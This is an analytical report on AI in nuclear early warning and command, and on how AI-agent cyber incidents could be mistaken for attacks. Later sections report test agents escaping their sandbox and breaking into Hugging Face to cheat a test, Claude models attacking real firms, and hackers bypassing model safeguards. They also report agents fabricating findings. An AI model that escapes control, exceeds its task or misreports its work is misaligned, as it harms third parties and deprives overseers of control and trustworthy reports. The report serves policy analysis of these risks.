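| Assessment | Officers judge whether the alarm is real, who fired and at what | No |
| Drafting of options | Staff turn existing war plans into choices for the leader | No |
| Authorisation | The leader decides | Yes |
| Transmission | Command posts pass the order to the crews | Probably not, once a person has given the order |
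| Launch | Crews check that the order is genuine and fire | Probably not, for the same reason |

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) searches official documents, technical journals, contracts and press reports for signs of AI in nuclear forces. The United States publishes far more on the subject than China does. Much of the survey concerns systems that AI could improve, or that outsiders think contain it, so a weapon's inclusion does not prove that it contains AI. The survey does not cover Russia, where the public evidence is even poorer.

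### Sensing and warning

American early warning is already partly automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a system in which software detects and tracks possible launches and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. There is no record of its use in the live warning system.

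In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for AI software to identify space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. The unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Some alerts would go to analysts, some to people who only supervise, and some straight into "automated workflows". The request does not mention nuclear command, but a nuclear warning centre would be an obvious user because it watches for the same missiles.

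Another American effort aims to give warning before a missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is entering "left of launch" work, in which the armed forces try to predict an enemy launch and disrupt it in advance. A prediction gives more time to respond than a satellite's detection of a missile's hot plume, but it is less certain because it is inferred from what the other side seems to be preparing.

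China is building a network of over-the-horizon radars and warning satellites. Its state-owned missile maker CASIC began work in 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars, and the air force's early-warning academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders. Both are research projects. Saalman infers that AI would help Chinese forces sift warning data faster, but cites no document showing this use in a nuclear command post. The AI "early warning platform" in a 2020 Chinese military contract warns of cyber attacks, not missile attacks.

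Russia runs its own warning satellites and radars. Whether AI processes their data is a matter of guesswork outside Russia.

### Assessment and options

Assessment is harder to automate because officers have to judge what the other government is doing as well as what the sensor detected. Agahi points out that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

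American officials have described AI at this stage mostly as an aspiration. Saalman records that in March 2025 General Cotton told the Senate there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". His successor at Strategic Command, Correll, went further, saying that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning and command would have a "possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wants AI to preserve human judgment, but did not say how a commander would know whether it had.

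Outside experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear systems. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one nuclear use they mention is in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that integration is under way but the safety frameworks to manage it are not. Both may be right, because AI could shape a nuclear assessment without anyone having approved a nuclear AI programme. The Pentagon used AI to analyse intelligence in its 2026 campaign against Iran, and intelligence of that kind also reaches the people who would assess a nuclear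 alarm.

The use of AI to draft a leader's options has attracted less attention than its use in warning, and perhaps deserves more. US Strategic Command and other commands propose and vet targets long before any crisis, and senior officers advise the president on the choices. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced pilot projects to bring generative AI into 15 kinds of work, including command and control and decision support. The Chinese ground force has given a contract to 4Paradigm, which sells an automated machine-learning platform for modelling and decision-making. Neither case is publicly known to involve nuclear options, and the ground force does not run China's nuclear missiles. But if such software did draft a leader's options, it could leave out the option of waiting or attach a poorly founded casualty estimate to it, and neither would breach the pledge.

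### Authorisation, transmission and launch

In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. That promise is much wider than the pledge to China, because "informing" covers warning and assessment. The Trump administration published no review of its own in 2025 but has not withdrawn the earlier wording, so Saalman treats the position as unclear.

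In China, authority over nuclear weapons rests with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 says that humans should control "relevant weapon systems", but does not single out nuclear weapons as the pledge did a year earlier. The new wording could cover more weapons, but it also lets Beijing decide which ones are relevant. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that states have never agreed on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the broad principle will mean little until cooperative agreements turn it into operational safeguards.

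The best-known attempt to automate part of this step is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. The Soviets built it to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed their leaders. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system watched for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer on duty. Because that officer was human, a government could run Perimeter and truthfully say that a person made the decision.

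Schwartz and Horowitz worry that Russia might go further and automate a launch to make a threat believable, for example by warning NATO that machines would respond if it defended Estonia. They tested such a threat on British members of parliament and the public, and concluded that governments should take the possibility seriously. They offer no evidence that Moscow is building such a system. Two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have proposed a dead hand for the United States, which would contradict its declared policy. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, included the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

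The documented use of AI in transmitting orders is the American work on network security. Saalman also lists radio receivers, aircrew terminals and the president's conference lines as equipment into which the US Air Force might put AI. The Chinese arrangement is probably simpler, with orders passing from the Central Military Commission to the launch units and skipping the regional commands. This saves time but also removes a layer of officers who might question a strange order.

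The American Minuteman III missile uses inertial navigation and does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident submarine missile. AI helps maintain the B-52 bomber and plan its missions. Saalman infers from what China's hypersonic gliders and DF-26 missile have to do that they are strong candidates for AI guidance. Some of these weapons can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and American policy requires "human control" over nuclear use but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional force. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which would presumably have to steer itself for a long way after a person launched it.

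### The minutes available

An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. The political scientist Nathan Orlando estimates that hypersonic weapons and radar evasion could leave three minutes for a decision, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report on his journal article.

A leader has only part of a missile's flight time in which to decide. Sensors first have to detect the missile, officers have to check the report, and someone has to find the leader and explain it. Crews then need time to receive the order and fire before the warheads land. If these steps took 20 minutes, the leader would have ten minutes to decide during a 30-minute flight, but none during a submarine-launched missile's 12-minute flight unless officers dropped some of the checks. Ronald Reagan complained in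 his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. Gryazin writes in *Beyond the Rome Declaration* that as warning times shrink, so do the opportunities to verify, consult and exercise political judgement.

The deadline applies only to a state that intends to fire before the enemy's warheads land, which analysts call launch on warning. The United States and Russia have long kept this option, mainly because their silo-based missiles cannot move and the enemy knows where they are. A leader who trusts the country's submarines to survive can wait for detonations to confirm that the attack is real.

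China traditionally kept its nuclear force small, promised never to use it first, and expected to absorb an attack before retaliating, but this may be changing. Al Jazeera's *World on the cusp of a new nuclear arms race, says SIPRI* reported in 2025 that China might be developing a launch-on-warning capability and was building 350 new silos. By January 2026, China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. The November 2025 white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China wants for its nuclear forces. The Pentagon has said for several years that China is working towards what the Chinese call an early-warning counterstrike.

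The evidence that China is adopting launch on warning is suggestive but incomplete. A state that puts missiles in silos has a strong reason to want launch on warning, because silos make good targets. But the estimate that China has only 34 deployed warheads implies that most of its silo missiles do not normally carry one, and a missile without a warhead cannot be used within minutes of an alarm. China may be building the capability and keeping it in reserve for a crisis.

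If China does adopt launch on warning, false alarms will matter much more than they used to. A mistaken warning that would only have put forces on alert under the old posture could lead Chinese officers to launch what they believed was retaliation but was in fact the first use of nuclear weapons. China would also be relying on a warning system with far fewer years of mistakes to learn from than the American or Russian one.

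### What an alarm is worth

How far a leader should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the relation:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

A hypothetical sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of its checks. In calm times, the chance of an attack at any given check might be 1 in 100,000. Over ten million checks there would then be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so any given alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

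If a crisis raised the prior chance of attack to 1 in 100, 10,000 checks would again include 100 attacks and produce 99 correct alarms, but only about ten false ones. The same alarm from the same sensor would then mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

These figures are illustrative, and a real system that checked its data every few seconds would need a far lower false-alarm rate. Extending the example can show what AI might change.

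| Evidence | Chance of attack, calm | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 1% | 91% |
| The same, with AI cutting false alarms to a tenth | 9% | 99% |
| One sensor raises an alarm, a second independent one stays silent | 0.01% | 9% |
| Two independent sensors both raise an alarm | 91% | 99.99% |

The second row implies both a benefit and a risk. AI that removed nine in ten false alarms would spare officers many frights. Each remaining alarm would rightly be more convincing, but in a crisis this would give a leader almost no statistical reason to doubt it. If that alarm were false, the leader would need some other reason to question it.

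In the third row, the estimated chance that an attack is under way during a crisis falls from 91 to 9 per cent when a second sensor detects nothing, which is why the American system compares satellites with radars. This estimate holds only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that merges both data streams into a single alert. Such software could introduce a fault that affects both streams, and it could also hide disagreements between them from the officer.

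A confidence score is also hard to interpret, because an officer cannot tell from the number alone whether the software has already allowed for the political situation. If it has, an anxious officer who allows for the situation again counts the crisis twice. If it has not, the score may be nearly meaningless. On 5 October 1960 a new radar in Greenland warned the North American air defence command, NORAD, of a Soviet missile attack with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Its signals had bounced off the moon as it rose over Norway, according to RTVI's account of Orlando's article. The radar's figure did not take into account that the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States that day unlikely.

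### Automation bias

An officer will reason this way only if he or she stops to question the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed the mistake and they knew the gauges were reliable.

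Missile-warning officers train for years and know what is at stake, unlike students at a simulator. In a later experiment closer to military work, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Training may therefore help, though a short course could leave officers knowing just enough about AI to over-trust it.

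Warning work probably makes the bias worse. Officers have little time, and a reliable system can build up years of trust without ever facing a real attack. An AI recommendation may also come without reasons that a person can examine, and SIPRI (2025) warns that such opaque recommendations can tilt a decision-maker towards acting. As a conventional precedent, Agahi cites the American strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. In Agahi's account, those responsible relied on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence. A nuclear alarm would allow less time for verification than a planned air strike does.

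### Three false alarms and what stopped them

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar operators, who had seen no attack, and called off the alert within minutes.

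An AI program that analyzed only the pattern on the screens would have made the false alarm worse. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train such a program partly on simulations. The false attack was itself a simulation, so it would have matched the training data very well. A program that traced each missile on the screen back to a sensor reading, as the officers did by telephone, would have found no matching readings and exposed the error in seconds.

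On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip began putting the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles. The displays showed two incoming missiles, then 220, and the numbers kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers concluded that the equipment was at fault because displays at different command posts showed different numbers and the sensors reported no launches. The false alarm recurred three days later.

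AI trained to recognise failing equipment would probably have caught this fault, because the numbers reported in a real attack would not grow by having twos inserted into them. An ordinary error check on the messages would probably have caught it too, without AI. A system that merged the inconsistent numbers into one estimate before anybody saw them would have been dangerous, because it would have hidden the officers' best clue.

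On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of five American missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that the United States would not open a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars did not confirm the launch. He treated the alarm as false, although he later said he was far from sure.

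It is hard to know whether Petrov's superiors would have ordered a launch if he had passed the warning on as genuine. Orlando believes they almost certainly would have, but they too would have been waiting for the radars, and a report of five missiles might have puzzled them as much as it puzzled him. Petrov added a judgement about American intentions that was not in the satellite data. A modern program trained on years of cloud reflections might well have rejected the signal before it reached him. But the engineers in 1983 had not foreseen that particular angle of sunlight, so their training data would have lacked it too. Petrov was also sceptical partly because the system was poor, and an officer with a better one would have had less reason to doubt its warning.

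In all three cases, people had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. Faults in the warning system caused the first two alarms, and software that could find such faults would have helped. None of the three cases is much evidence for automating the assessment itself.

### The case that AI would steady nuclear decisions

People who favour AI in early warning can make a reasonable case from the same history, since those alarms happened partly because the machines were crude. Agahi describes three improvements that do not require a computer to judge anyone's intentions. AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could distinguish missiles from other objects by their speed and shape. It could also monitor the sensors for odd readings that suggest a malfunction, which is directly relevant to the failure of 1980.

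Some Chinese scholars agree. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, summarised by Saalman, argued that rivals who distrust each other have trouble judging each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University similarly suggested that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgement. The Tsinghua report also warned that better reconnaissance would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate by making its mobile missiles easier to find. Other Chinese experts have less confidence in the software. A former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave decision-makers doubting the system in an emergency.

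The other argument for using AI is that it could save time. If AI did in seconds what takes analysts several minutes, a leader could use those minutes to make a telephone call or take a second look. Since a leader may otherwise have only six minutes, three more would be a great improvement. Such savings are plausible in assessment, where people have to collect and compare reports, but less so in detection, which machines already do quickly.

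Whether leaders would get the extra time depends on how armed forces use it. A commander could wait longer before waking the president, or could use the speed to prepare a faster launch. In its request, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for understanding "fast enough to drive operational decisions". This suits missile defence, where a slow answer is useless. In nuclear command, a system built to the same specification would deliver a recommendation early, and the people around the leader might take that as a reason to decide early.

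Any warning system has a threshold for reporting an attack, and engineers who raise it to avoid false alarms will miss more real attacks. Good AI can reduce both errors, but a government must still choose where to set the threshold. One that fears losing its whole force in a surprise attack may use the better technology to avoid missing any attack, and continue to tolerate false alarms. A state with vulnerable silos and a new launch-on-warning posture would be most tempted to do this.

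The case for AI is strongest for tools that check the sensors and leave the officer with separate streams of evidence to compare, and weakest for tools that combine everything into a single score. No government has published error rates for either kind, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI now entering these systems has made false alarms more or less likely. Washington does not know how readily China's warning software reports an attack, and Beijing knows only slightly more about America's.

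## How an AI incident could be mistaken for an attack

The missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were false, and officers could find that out by checking another source. A cyber incident is harder to dismiss because the intruder in the network is real. Suppose one country's autonomous program enters a rival's military network, although nobody in its own government sent it there. The rival would be right that foreign software had broken in, but could easily mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

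### The scenarios of September 2026

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai described how this might happen. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* uses their account to argue for safeguards such as red lines around nuclear command systems. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

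Sisson worries that one country's autonomous system could attack the other's nuclear command network or important infrastructure without orders. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson thinks such a system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. For example, if the Pentagon told an AI agent to map a Chinese military supply network, the agent might mistake a command network for the supply network, enter the command network because this helped with its task, or be taken over by a third country. In each case, Chinese defenders would find American software inside a command network.

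Jiang describes two automated systems reacting to each other. One country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity and responds without waiting for a person. The other side takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. The original activity might have been harmless, such as a badly configured scan, and each government could honestly conclude from its own records that the other had struck first. Officers on both sides deliberately switched their systems on, but nobody ordered this exchange, so the escalation would be partly inadvertent and partly accidental.

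*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) gave a similar warning the same month, and added that an erroneous alert or a misclassified object could be as dangerous as an unintended cyber operation. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue, so this is not independent support, but it suggests that specialists in contact with both governments now share the concern.

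### Was it deliberate, and who ordered it?

Investigators can learn which machines an intruder reached and what it copied. They normally cannot learn what instructions an AI agent had, because its owner has those. An agent that exceeds its orders may use the same tools as one that follows them. The victim could ask the other government whether the intrusion was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was.

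*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) points out that analysts attribute an intrusion more accurately the longer they work on it, but that leaders in a crisis may have to decide before the analysts finish. Those leaders may then feel compelled to blame the country they are already confronting. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government "assumed" that Baghdad was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel.

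China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to get into American nuclear networks. If American defenders found a North Korean intruder during a crisis over Taiwan, they would probably suspect Beijing first. During the Cold War some American strategists worried that China might start a war between the two superpowers by secretly firing on one of them. Acton considers that fear absurd but thinks a cyber intrusion could accidentally have a similar effect. A hijacked AI agent would make the error harder to correct, because good forensic work would trace the software to its innocent owner.

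A government may also conclude that it is under attack when there is no intruder. A well-designed cyberattack can look like a malfunction, so a government that thinks its rival is very skilled may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Operators have their own reason to prefer this explanation, since they might otherwise get the blame for a failed component. News of more capable AI hackers could make the mistake more common even if the rival never used them.

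### Spying or preparing to strike?

A victim that managed to identify the intruder's owner would still have to work out the purpose of the intrusion. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of escalation risks in a crisis between the United States and China, explains why this is hard. Serious cyberattacks need long reconnaissance inside the target network because the attackers have to tailor their code to it. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges followed months, if not years, of such work. The American armed forces call this reconnaissance operational preparation of the environment. At this stage an attacker acts much like a spy, breaking in, staying hidden and studying the system.

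Intruders who break into a network to spy on it can also use that access to sabotage it. There is some evidence that the operation behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, the first of two, began as espionage.

The type of network sometimes suggests whether an intruder is spying or preparing sabotage. A hacker inside the controls of a power station is more likely to be preparing sabotage, because there are few secrets to collect there. But a nuclear command network is attractive for both purposes. Every nuclear-armed state wants to watch its rival's forces, especially during a crisis, if only to detect preparations for an attack. Acton adds that even proof that malware could only collect data would not settle whether its owner was planning an attack. The owner could send something worse through the same security hole until the defenders found and closed it.

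Defenders can also misread an intrusion because of when they find it. Attackers usually have to begin preparing months or years before a crisis, but defenders search hardest once it has started. Defenders may therefore find an old intrusion in the first week of a confrontation and mistake it for a response to that week's events. AI that searches networks faster would probably uncover more of these old intrusions, including some during a crisis.

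### Will more follow?

An approaching missile gives leaders only minutes to respond. They would feel the same deadline after an intrusion only if they thought it was the first step in something larger.

A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network has some reason to fear an attack. It rarely learns whether it has hidden its mobile missiles from satellites, but catching an intruder shows that at least some of its defences have failed, and it may fear that the intruder has already passed on the missiles' locations. Acton doubts that any cyberattack could permanently switch off a nuclear force, since states keep several communications systems and could improvise others. At best, it would be a "pause button" that delayed retaliation. The victim could still be alarmed, even though an intruder cannot disarm a country alone, because the obvious use of a pause is to attack with other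 weapons before it ends.

China or Russia might conclude from an AI incident that the United States was trying to stop it from retaliating, and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, so it would be more likely to see an intrusion into its warning system as the prelude to a nuclear attack, a mistake Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

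A false missile alarm ends when no warheads arrive, but a cyber scare has no such end point, because defenders who remove one intruder cannot prove that there are no others. If the intruder were an AI agent that had escaped its owner's control, it might keep operating while its owner's government was promising that the intrusion had stopped.

### Shared satellites

Entanglement makes these mistakes more likely, because an operation against conventional forces can reach nuclear ones. The main example in Acton's 2018 article is the American early-warning system. The danger is easiest to see in a conventional war over Taiwan:

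1. China fires conventional missiles at American bases in the Pacific.
2. American early-warning satellites detect the launches, and missile defences use the data.
3. China now has a good conventional reason to disable the satellites or hack the stations on the ground that control them.
4. The same satellites would give Washington its first warning of a Chinese nuclear launch. American officers cannot tell whether Beijing is protecting its conventional missiles or preparing to hide nuclear ones.

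Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls attacks that damage a nuclear system as a by-product "incidental attacks". All three powers plan to strike an enemy's command and communications in a conventional war, and the United States reduced its spare capacity after the Cold War to save money. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review tried to deter such attacks by raising the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton thinks the threat is disproportionate and rivals may dismiss it as bluster.

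China could face the same problem. If the United States deploys long-range conventional hypersonic gliders, early-warning satellites will probably be the best existing way to detect their launch, and American planners will have a new reason to attack China's satellites. If China has adopted launch on warning by then, its leaders might fear losing their silo-based missiles unless they fire them at once.

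Malware that one country placed in another's conventional military network might spread to a connected nuclear network, causing an incidental attack. Physically separating the networks helps but does not always work, and some nuclear-armed states may not have tried. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has missiles or aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, which connects the two sets of networks. An AI agent might be harder to contain than ordinary malware because it can search for routes that its designers did not foresee.

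Chinese and Russian experts differ on how exposed their countries' nuclear command systems are to hacking. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, two Chinese scholars whom Acton cites, found their colleagues acutely aware that hackers might infiltrate China's system. Three Russian experts, including a former general in the strategic missile forces, thought isolation probably protected Russia's system. Another Russian scholar thought cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. A government that shared this scholar's view would be the most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

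### A Chinese operation with an American model

No government has publicly reported an AI agent accidentally entering a nuclear network, but two sets of events in 2025 and 2026 show how people attribute intrusions by AI agents.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company had "high confidence" in this attribution. The group had bypassed the model's safety restrictions and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

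People set up this operation deliberately. But an organisation that identified the intruder's model would have found an American product, which is poor evidence of which government was responsible if anyone can rent or download a model. Anthropic could study what the hackers did because they were using its own service, an advantage that no victim had. If they had run a downloadable model on their own computers, no company could have observed them in this way. Anthropic published its finding about two months after it detected the campaign, and although it may have reached its conclusion much sooner, it is unlikely to have done so within minutes.

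The campaign also showed that an agent's owner may not know what the agent has done. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that the model sometimes overstated its findings or fabricated data. An intelligence service using such an agent might wrongly believe it had entered a network, or unintentionally give its leaders a false account of an incident.

Both governments have reasons to use these tools. In its cyber strategy, the US government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend networks and disrupt opponents, according to Just Security.

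### An agent that nobody sent

The second case is closer to Sisson's scenario. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

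*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds two earlier warnings to OpenAI's timeline. Together with the victim's account, *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), it shows who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
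| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity; staff on call decided not to stop the test |
| 11–13 July | The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems; OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but did not know which model it used |
| 19 July | A separate alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |
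| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion into Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). Conditions for attribution were unusually good, because both companies had every reason to want the truth and OpenAI could read its agents' written reasoning.

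If the victim had been a Chinese military institute, Beijing might have asked Washington on 16 July whether an American agent was responsible. American officials could have checked with OpenAI, received an honest but mistaken denial, and passed it on. Five days later they would have had to retract it and explain that the agent had broken in to cheat on a test. That explanation would have been true, but a suspicious general would have found it hard to believe.

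Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better still. But the analysis mainly showed what the agents had done and did not reveal who owned them, and even a few hours would be too long for a leader who expected missiles within minutes.

After OpenAI disclosed its case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. A configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, although the models' instructions said that everything they encountered was simulated. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that one model attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional target, and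 continued even after recognising that the company was probably real. A different model stopped when it realised this. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches until Anthropic told them.

Armed forces also rehearse against copies of an enemy's networks. If someone made a similar configuration error, an AI agent practising on a replica of a Chinese command system could attack the real one while following its instructions.

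The 2026 incidents provide less evidence about hijacking, but OpenAI's investigation found that its agents did not consistently treat goals from other agents as untrusted. An outsider posing as another agent might therefore be able to redirect a military system with the same weakness.

### Why cyber operations have seldom led to escalation

The main objection to this argument is that states have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies based on real incidents, surveys and simulations find little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation. Russia's NotPetya operation of 2017 reportedly caused more than $10 billion of damage, and no government responded with force. Trump still travelled to Beijing six months after Anthropic accused a Chinese state group of using its model to spy.

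Governments show this restraint partly because most cyberattacks do too little damage to be worth a war. *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, which Lonergan wrote with Shawn Lonergan, adds that secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down. Governments also hesitate to use a valuable source of intelligence as a weapon, because an attack may expose it.

The evidence has a serious gap, however. When *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* appeared in 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. Most of the evidence therefore comes from calmer times or weaker opponents, and much of the survey and simulation work used American participants. The study instead examined both countries' official statements, doctrine and military organisation. It found that American policy recognised the danger of confusing espionage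 with preparation for an attack. Chinese writers recognised that the two were hard to distinguish but did not discuss the risk of escalation, though Jiang's work suggests that this has begun to change. The study concluded that the risk could not be dismissed, though it noted that its evidence could also support the opposite view.

The Lonergan book makes an exception for cyber threats to nuclear command, which it treats as one of the few routes to inadvertent escalation. The sceptics and Acton disagree about cyber operations in general, but both worry about the few networks on which nuclear retaliation depends.

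The war-game study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggests that the attacker's confidence may be more dangerous than the victim's fear. Players who were confident they could hack the enemy's nuclear systems had an incentive to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. Players whose own systems were vulnerable had an incentive to automate launch authority or hand it to lower-ranking officers, which raises the risk of an accident. If that is right, an AI agent that exaggerates its success at hacking could endanger both sides even if the victim never misreads an intrusion.

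Autonomy could weaken the old restraint because much of it depends on people choosing what to attack. An officer may leave a nuclear network alone to protect an intelligence source or avoid a diplomatic disaster, and can refer a doubtful case to a superior. An agent looking for the quickest way to complete its task may do neither. Agents also work quickly. Serious cyberattacks have traditionally taken too long to prepare once a crisis has started, but OpenAI's agents spread through a technology company's systems in about three days. Nuclear networks are much better protected, so the comparison is rough, but a government could no longer assume that an intruder found during a crisis had got in before it began.

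AI autonomy could also make restraint easier. After the public and embarrassing incidents of 2026, a government that says its software acted without orders is more believable than it would have been a year earlier. A leader who does not want a war could accept that explanation without looking weak. Leaders are more likely to accept it after a theft of data from a ministry than after an intrusion into a missile-warning centre, because a country that wrongly accepts it in the second case could lose its ability to retaliate.

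## How a crisis escalates, and what war games show

A government that finds foreign software in its missile-warning network has to judge how likely an attack is. It also has to consider whether its rival expects an attack, because a rival that does may strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small chance of war could grow through a "multiplier" effect, with each side fearing what the other feared. His example was a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

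### Fear that feeds on itself

A simple model makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose peace costs a country nothing. Striking first costs it F, mainly through the enemy's retaliation, and suffering the first strike costs it S. S is larger than F, because a country that strikes first destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise hit it. If the government puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting costs it p × S on average, while striking costs it F for certain. Striking is the cheaper choice when:

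p > F ÷ S

If F is 80 and S is 100, the government strikes when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80 per cent. If better weapons cut F to 60, the threshold drops to 60 per cent. In both cases peace is still by far the best outcome, and the government would strike only because it feared being attacked.

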